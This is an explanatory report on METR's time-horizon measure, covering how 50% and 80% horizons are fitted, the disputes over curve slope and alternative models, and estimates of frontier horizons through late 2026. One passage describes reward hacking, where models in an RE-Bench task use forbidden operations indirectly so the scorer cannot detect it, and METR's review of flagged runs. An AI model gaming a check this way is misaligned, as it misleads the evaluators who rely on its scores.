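# Month-long tasks at 80% reliability as a threshold for AI automating cognitive work: how the forecasts are made and why their dates differ

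## The claim and the measure behind it

Researchers who forecast AI progress often measure an AI system by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Most of the measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the spring of 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person just under two hours, and that task length had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years. Some forecasters extend the trend to tasks that take a month, and expect AI to be capable of most cognitive work once it can complete those tasks 80% of the time.

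This claim combines a threshold with a date. The threshold is the ability to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability, which the claim treats as enough for broad automation, meaning AI able to do most of the tasks that people do at a computer, at acceptable quality and cost. (Whether firms then use it is a separate question.) The date, called the crossing date, is when the best models reach that threshold. Either part of the claim could be wrong on its own. Models might reach month-long tasks on schedule but still be unable to do a great deal of office work, because it differs from the tasks that were measured. Or the threshold might be right, but progress might stall at week-long tasks.

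The writer Benjamin Todd gave the proponents' reason in a March 2025 essay. He argued that most valuable work doesn't come in well-defined, hour-long pieces, so a chatbot that answers hard science questions still replaces few workers. An AI that can carry out a multi-week project by itself is more like an employee whom a manager briefs and then leaves alone, and longer projects, even a doctoral thesis, break into chunks of about that size. The news outlet Transformer reports in *Against the METR graph* that researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly post METR's graph, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

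### What a time horizon is

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They objected that models outgrow ordinary benchmarks too quickly for any single test to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025, and that a percentage score has no obvious meaning outside the test. They instead rated each task by its human completion time, which is how long a skilled person new to the project takes to finish it. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a stated probability, called the reliability. A model therefore has a 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon, and METR reads both off one curve fitted to the model's successes and failures.

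One task in the study, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. Another takes 56 minutes: the programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples. A subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can take an expert several hours to fix. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data by writing custom code for a graphics chip. The goal is to make the program thirty times faster without breaking any of its functions.

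Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The first misinterpretation he listed is a common one, that the horizon is how long an AI can work unattended. The horizon is measured by the time a person would need for the task. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run all night on a task that takes a person ten minutes, and fail. The length of an unsupervised run is therefore not evidence of a long or a short horizon.

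"Succeeds half the time" means something between always solving the same half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each of them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running the model again helps only with the inconsistent ones.

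The word "task" is also narrower here than in ordinary speech. METR means a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people, or copies of a model, could each take one. Debugging a complex system is a better example of long work, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Plenty of jobs that fill a person's month therefore contain no month-long task. Someone who processes invoices for four weeks has done many short tasks, and an AI would not need a one-month horizon to take them over.

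### Whose hours they are

METR gets most of its human completion times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the longer tasks in the 2025 study, METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

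A task's rating is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow run than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

These people are new to each task, which is why METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 93, and no model succeeded in about 30 runs. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but the maintainers'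 times badly. METR had both times for only four issues, and it designs the tasks in its suite to need little background, so the gap there should be smaller. Even so, a newcomer gets less done in a month than an experienced employee, which matters for the claim about month-long tasks.

The human times are least reliable for long tasks, on which the forecast depends most. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR discarded the failures, partly because its pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on tasks they might not finish. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what the models can do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, adjusted the data for the failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January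 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the figure for any recent model literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The estimated rate of growth is more robust. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR put its strongest people on its hardest tasks, which would change the slope.

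### The 2025 study

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems, supplied 97, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take about eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66 for the study. Each is a single step that takes between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The study needed these short tasks to measure models from before 2023, which scored zero or close to it on everything longer.

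The researchers then tested 12 models that were at or near the state of the art when released, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its o3 in 2025. Each model worked inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands and see the results, and made about eight attempts at each task. Software scored every attempt. When a task gave a graded score, the researchers converted it to a pass or a fail, using human performance as the threshold.

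GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. The models between them lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, which is growth of about 3.4 times a year. Most later discussion gives this doubling time as "seven months". o3 was clearly above the line, which hinted at faster growth since 2024, but the study had too few models from that period to rule out noise.

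Kwa and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. METR replaced the original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1 in January 2026 and then with TH2 in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an updated assessment that November. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

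### Where the month came from

The one-month mark predates the graph. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) by task length, instead of treating it as something a system either has or lacks. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients. A one-month AGI can do things like found a startup, supervise large projects, write a new operating system and make novel scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI beats people at basically everything, since almost any longer project can be split into parts that don't need the full context. Ngo expected length to matter because staying coherent over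 time is hard, for people too, and because training on long tasks takes more computing power and more calendar time. In the comments on the post, Ngo guessed, "very haphazard[ly]", that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which means doubling about every five and a half months, not far from the rate METR later measured.

Kwa and colleagues took the month from Ngo's list and added their own reason for using it. A new employee takes about a month to finish learning the job and start being worth the salary, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the background of a job as a person does. They counted the month as 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year, and later forecasts use the same figure. Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation reached a one-month horizon around 2029.

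METR's one-month horizon borrows from Ngo's idea of one-month AGI but requires less. Ngo's AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's horizon requires a model to pass software and research tasks only half the time. Kwa and colleagues note the difference in scope. A model could reach METR's horizon and still be far from Ngo's AGI.

Different kinds of month-long work are also probably not equally hard for an AI. A commenter on Ngo's post contrasted summarising a 10,000-page book, which AI might manage early, with designing a new type of laser sensor, where the engineer spends the month developing concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo granted that AI would not become capable of all month-long tasks at once, and held only that it would do so over a shorter period than one would otherwise expect. Kwa, in the METR note of January 2026, added that most month-long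 human work involves other people, while every task in METR's suite at that time was self-contained. So it's unclear whether an AI with a very long horizon could do a job alone, or would need the feedback that a manager normally gives.

### From 50% to 80%

The 2025 forecast used the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues computed the 80% horizon, which Kwa later called "kind of an afterthought", to check whether their choice of success rate had produced the trend. It had not, since the doubling time was 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

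Others took it more seriously because if an AI fails on half of its month-long projects, someone has to check all of them and redo half, so the work is hardly automated. At 80% reliability, one project in five fails, which is still a lenient standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, and that the horizon shrinks fast as the required rate rises. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes and, on a naive extension of the curve, a 99% horizon of under a minute.

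Nobody can measure the stricter levels well, however. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks in January 2026. The 80% level is therefore a compromise between what an employer would want and what the data can support. Naam (2026) notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that by November 2026 horizons were generally reported at either 50% or 80%. If horizons double every seven months, choosing 80% instead of 50% delays the crossing date by 14 to 18 months, because the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter.

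## How an 80% horizon is computed

METR takes the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so the factor of four to six between them depends only on how steeply that curve falls. The steepness is much harder to estimate than the 50% horizon, and most disputes about 80% horizons are about how steep the curve is.

### From test runs to a curve

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. METR says it then makes six independent runs on each task in the main suite. Each run continues until the agent finishes or hits a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The thousand or more runs should take about a day, but crashes, broken tasks and checking stretch the process to at least a week or two.

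Much of the checking is for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work. In one RE-Bench task, for example, the agent must build a text-predicting model from a limited set of operations that excludes division and exponentiation. Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary.

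METR also weights the tasks so that similar ones don't dominate the result. The tasks in TH1.1 fall into about 80 families, each with up to 20 similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. Each task gets a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

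That leaves a success rate and a human completion time for every task. METR assumes that a model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t follows this equation:

p = σ(β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The equation has two unknowns for each model, the 50% horizon h₅₀ and the slope β. When t equals h₅₀, the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5. Because the equation uses logarithms, only ratios of task length matter. Going from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same proportion as going from one hour to two. METR finds the values of h₅₀ and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It fits each model separately and uses release dates only when it plots the trend.

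To estimate the margin of error, METR randomly resamples its own data (first task families, then tasks within them, then runs) and recomputes the horizon thousands of times. The resulting intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. On the original task suite, the upper limit on the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 4.4 times the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the extra tasks reduced this to 2.3 times.

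### Reading off the 80% point

At 80% success the odds are four to one, and σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.39. Putting this into the equation gives the 80% horizon, h₈₀:

β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ h₈₀) = ln 4

log₂ h₈₀ = log₂ h₅₀ − (ln 4)/β

The 80% horizon is therefore (ln 4)/β doublings below the 50% horizon. For example, when METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The ratio is 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, so β is about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

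If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes and only the slope changes, a steeper curve with β = 1 puts the 80% horizon at 52 minutes, and a flatter one with β = 0.4 puts it at 12 minutes. A model with a steep curve completes nearly all tasks below a certain length and few above it, while a model with a flat curve has failures scattered over tasks of all lengths.

Differences in slope can also change the ranking of models. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 110 minutes, compared with METR's estimate at the time of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

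The curve is also flatter at 80% than at 50%, so a given error in the success rate changes the 80% horizon by a larger percentage. If GPT-5's true success rate were five percentage points higher at every length, its 50% horizon would rise by 28%, to 175 minutes, and its 80% horizon by about 42%, to 36 minutes.

### Why the slope is uncertain

Much of the trouble comes from very easy tasks. The logistic curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, but models occasionally fail even trivial ones. One such failure makes the data a thousand times less probable under a curve that gives a 99.9% chance of success, but only ten times less probable under one that gives 90%. A few failures are enough to flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

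METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. It recalculated the model's horizons with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes had therefore roughly halved the 80% horizon, which is meant to describe tasks of an hour or two.

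METR also flattened the curves by mistake. Until March 2026, its code used regularisation, a standard statistical technique, but penalised large values of β too strongly. This generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The August 2025 figures for GPT-5 predate the correction, so its actual slope was probably somewhat steeper than 0.57.

The estimated horizon depends on the choice of curve. METR fitted 11 alternatives to the Opus 4.6 data, including curves that level off just below 100% and methods that assume no particular shape. Estimates from reasonable choices differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. METR then tested how well each method predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that the differences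 between models' individual slopes are mostly noise.

With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to a little over eight, and its 80% horizon rises from about 70 minutes to about 95, so the ratio between them falls from ten to five. If the shared slope is right, the formula makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of h₅₀ for every model, so it adds no information to the 50% horizon. The two trends then have the same doubling time, and an 80% forecast is the 50% forecast with a fixed delay.

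Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If a task that takes four hours is rated at 30 minutes, for example, models' failures on it lower the curve at 30 minutes. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. Most of these corrections would lengthen the 80% horizon, but another reasonable change, leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, shortens it for most recent models.

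In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. A twofold error in an 80% horizon would not be surprising. If the doubling time is constant, an error of that size shifts the date of crossing the month-long threshold by one doubling time, or seven months at the 2025 rate.

### The half-life model

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length, but it doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with an explanation attached. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the work, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

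p = 0.5^(t/h₅₀)

GPT-5 would succeed on half of 137-minute tasks, a quarter of tasks twice as long, and an eighth of tasks three times as long. In general, doubling the length squares the success rate. This explains why an AI that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

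Solving 0.5^(h₈₀/h₅₀) = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h₈₀ = (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) × h₅₀, or 0.32 × h₅₀. For GPT-5 that is 44 minutes, whereas METR reported 25 minutes. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h₅₀, or two minutes for GPT-5. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. The table compares the two curves for GPT-5.

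| Human completion time | Success on the logistic curve | Success on the half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 1% |

Ord compared the half-life curve with the data for six agents in the 2025 study and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. It also needs one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the six, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the half-life curve's ratio of 0.32, given the noise.

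Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k for how the risk of failure changes during a task. A k of 1 means constant risk, as in the half-life model, and a k below 1 means falling risk. Hamilton found values around 0.6, significantly below 1 for every model. Setting k to 0.6 makes the 80% horizon 0.15 × h₅₀, or 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is much closer to METR's 25 minutes than the half-life model's 44 is.

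So a curve flatter than the half-life model's fits the data better, but neither the Weibull nor the logistic is clearly the better fit. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better, and METR found little difference between them in its own tests on left-out tasks. The two give similar 80% horizons. Hamilton's k also changed little as models improved, which agrees with METR's finding that one slope is enough for all of them.

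The falling risk that Hamilton measured could come entirely from differences between tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable as it gets further into a task. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the risk is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on 47% of one-hour tasks. Squaring that would give 22% for two-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 44%, because it fails nearly all the hard tasks at either length and still completes most of the easy ones.

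The same caution applies to people. Hamilton's k for METR's human testers was 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly than the models' as tasks get longer. At an equal 50% horizon, people would do worse than models on very short tasks and better on very long ones. But the human data combine people of different abilities, which alone would flatten the curve.

### What the 80% averages over

An 80% horizon of 25 minutes describes a model's average success rate across tasks of about that length, and its chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. If it had an 80% chance on each task, six runs on the same task would all succeed only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26), and most tasks would show a mixture of passes and failures. But in METR's data, as the previous section described, GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks around 137 minutes long and always failed another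 third.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) checked this pattern across the whole TH1.1 suite. If runs were independent and the fitted curve gave each task's true success rate, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were. An 80% success rate therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks. The model can do most tasks of that length dependably, can't do some at all, and is inconsistent on the rest.

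This also means that repeated runs add little information and precision depends on the number of tasks. In 2025 the best models had 50% horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reports only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. A model that happened to be good at a few of them could get a much longer estimated horizon.

Tasks that take humans the same time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI, so human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured this spread with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each examinee and the difficulty of each question together. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two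 standard deviations, a ten-minute task is about as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

With a spread like that, "80% success" could mean two different things. If a model's success rates on three tasks of the same length are 99%, 90% and 30%, it succeeds 90% of the time on the task of middling difficulty but only 73% of the time on one picked at random. Moss calls these the "typical" and "marginal" rates. The two horizons are the same at 50%, but in his model they differ by about a factor of ten at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was less than a minute, while METR had reported 15 minutes. The marginal figure is the relevant one for an employer who hands over whatever task comes up next.

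Moss first took METR's figure to be the typical one, which would have made it far too optimistic. Kwa replied that it is closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. Moss accepted that it isn't the typical figure but doubted that it is the marginal one. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model using the marginal definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

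Barry suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That seems likely, since METR had only rough estimates for most of its long tasks. Barry's calculation kept the roughly estimated tasks separate. If Barry is right, METR's 80% horizons are somewhat too low.

### Tasks between two and thirty minutes

METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. This is roughly true over the full range of task lengths. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results, and finds that a straight line against the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

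Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for places where the straight line fails. They took METR's public TH1.1 results for 26 AI systems and replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. The spline was nearly straight except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, whatever their length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

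Part of the reason may be how METR timed the tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of human attempts and saw that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time is a poor measure of how hard the work is.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their spline on held-out families of tasks against a logistic curve with a shared slope, which was already better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. The spline did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12, including the measures based only on the 50% or the 80% horizon. So did a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for agreement between repeated runs. The improvement is modest, and for most individual models it is within the noise. Much of it comes from GPT-4-era models with 50% horizons of two to 15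 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide.

An 80% horizon is imprecise when it falls inside the flat stretch, as GPT-5's 25 minutes and o3's 20 minutes do. A model's success rate barely changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30, so a difference of a few percentage points could move the 80% crossing a long way. METR's curve doesn't show this because it crosses the flat stretch at the average slope. An increase in the 80% horizon from ten minutes to 20 therefore means little. This is much less of a problem for models whose 80% horizon is well past half an hour, such as Opus 4.6.

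Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's 50% horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph is therefore a good record of how models compare, even where the minutes on its axis are doubtful.

The one-month forecast also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time at the same rate up to 167 hours, although the longest tasks in the data take about 30. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the rate should stay the same. Another flat stretch between a day and a month would make the crossing date earlier, and a steep one would make it later. Kinniment and colleagues reported on longer tasks in November 2026, too late for this analysis to include them.

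### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The formula works for any success rate. For 99%, ln 99 replaces ln 4, which puts GPT-5's horizon at roughly half a minute, about eight doublings below its 50% horizon. The half-life model gives two minutes. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic predicts, although the two fit the data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

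More data could settle the matter, but Kwa thinks it would take hundreds of nearly faultless tasks, and they would also have to be very short. METR's suite has a gap where they are needed, between single-step tasks that take seconds and fuller tasks that mostly take more than four minutes. Short tasks are also hard to time. The usual set-up for human testers adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which hardly matters for a two-hour task but could double the measured length of a half-minute one.

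Some models may not have a 99% horizon. If a model fails one trivial task in 50, it can't reach 99% reliability however short the tasks are. One of the alternative curves METR tried caps success at 99.5%, a figure loosely based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. But each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, and the slope of that curve has hardly changed between models, so the similarity is weak evidence about how fast the rarest failures are disappearing.

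## What the 80% horizon is in late 2026

In November 2026, the best AI models probably had an 80% horizon of about eight hours, or one working day, but it could have been under three hours or as high as 40 hours. The range is wide because the task suite that METR used until the autumn is too easy to measure these models well, and the best-known figure from the new suite is probably a 50% horizon, not an 80% one.

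### The measurements so far

The table shows models that were at or near the top when METR measured them. METR has changed its suite twice, so each row lists the suite used.

| Model | Date of figure | Suite | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5, re-estimated | January 2026 | TH1.1 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | — |
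| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | TH1 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, re-estimated | January 2026 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | TH1.1 | 12 hours (5.3–66) | about 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) | about 3 hours (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | TH2 | about 40 hours (press report, probably at 50%) | about 8 hours (estimate) |

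The table has dashes because METR listed only 50% horizons when it released TH1.1. The two estimates in the last column are each a fifth of the model's 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR gets when it fits all models with a single slope.

Some of the differences between rows come from METR's methods. In February, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizons as 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and 63 minutes at 80%. In March it corrected the regularisation mistake described in the previous section, and the two horizons moved closer together.

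Changing the suite had a larger effect. GPT-5 had not changed since August 2025, but its 50% horizon was 55% longer when measured on TH1.1 in January 2026. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, including 26 that got new human completion times. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and attributes most of the changes in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

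METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built to run its tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch changed some results noticeably but in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3 fell from 94 to 78. On the new suite, the differences almost disappeared for the three models that METR tested with both programs.

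So growth rates can be misleading when the horizons were measured on different task suites. Mythos Preview's 16 hours is seven times GPT-5's original horizon but only four and a half times GPT-5's horizon on TH1.1. Some of the rise from 16 hours to 40 in the last two rows of the table may likewise come from the move to TH2.

The record also has gaps. METR says it has limited capacity and that readers should not treat its page as a complete list of the most capable models. In August 2026, the page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the TH1.1 graph ended with Mythos Preview in May. For the next six months, forecasters had no new METR figure for the best models.

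### GPT-6 Astra and the new suite

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The new suite, TH2, includes much longer tasks, as well as a few that call for judgment and that software can't score.

The Information reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the figure. It is a single round number for several models, so it can't be used to rank GPT-6 Astra against its rivals. It also comes without a success rate, and it matters a great deal whether that rate is 50% or 80%.

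The 40-hour figure is probably a 50% horizon. METR has used the 50% level for its headline figures since 2025. If 40 hours were the 80% horizon, the usual ratio of five would put the 50% horizon at around 200 hours. That is more than a work-month, and a journalist would surely have led with it. The 50% reading also fits the earlier measurements. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, and at that rate a horizon of 16 hours in April grows to about 42 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was new.

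The ratio of five gives GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of about eight hours. That ratio is uncertain, since the models in METR's 2025 study had ratios between four and six, and the curve METR fitted to Opus 4.6 alone gave ten. Astra's 80% horizon would be ten hours with a ratio of four, and four hours with a ratio of ten.

A separate estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The index isn't measured in human time, but many models have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, so a forecaster can convert one into the other. The writer Ramez Naam compared such conversions with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and concluded that forecasts based on METR's graph are far too optimistic. Naam's comparison puts the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This appears to be an 80% horizon, because Naam calls it 177 times Google's figure,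 which is about nine minutes at 80%.

The 26.7-hour estimate is more than three times the estimate of eight hours. But Naam also gives ratios for the particular models in the two companies' data, which imply 80% horizons of around nine hours for OpenAI's and six for Google's. The conversion assumes that the relation between ECI and horizon holds beyond the models METR has measured well, and the 26.7 hours depends on that assumption much more than the lower figures do. It deserves less weight than a measurement, but it is a reason not to rule out an 80% horizon of several days.

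Even on the lower reading of the press report, progress has been faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend alone would have given a little under 20 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

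### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, but its other 197 tasks are shorter, and only five of its tasks take more than 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1.

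Short tasks can't distinguish between strong models. Suppose two models have 50% horizons of 12 and 24 hours and curves with the typical slope (β of about 0.6). The table shows their expected success rates.

| Human completion time | 12-hour model | 24-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 59% | 72% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 59% |
| 30 hours | 31% | 45% |

The two models perform almost equally well on one-hour tasks. On the 31 long tasks, the stronger model would pass about four more than the weaker one, so most of the evidence for a doubling of the horizon comes from about four tasks.

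Luck in the choice of tasks can easily produce a difference that large. Repeated runs of a task mostly give the same result, so each long task is close to a single coin toss. With even chances, the number of passes out of 31 is typically about three above or below average, and one time in 20 it is off by more than five. A difference of about five passes changes the horizon by a factor of about 2.4. That is similar to the gap for Opus 4.6 between the estimate of 12 hours and the lower limit of 5.3 hours, a factor of 2.3.

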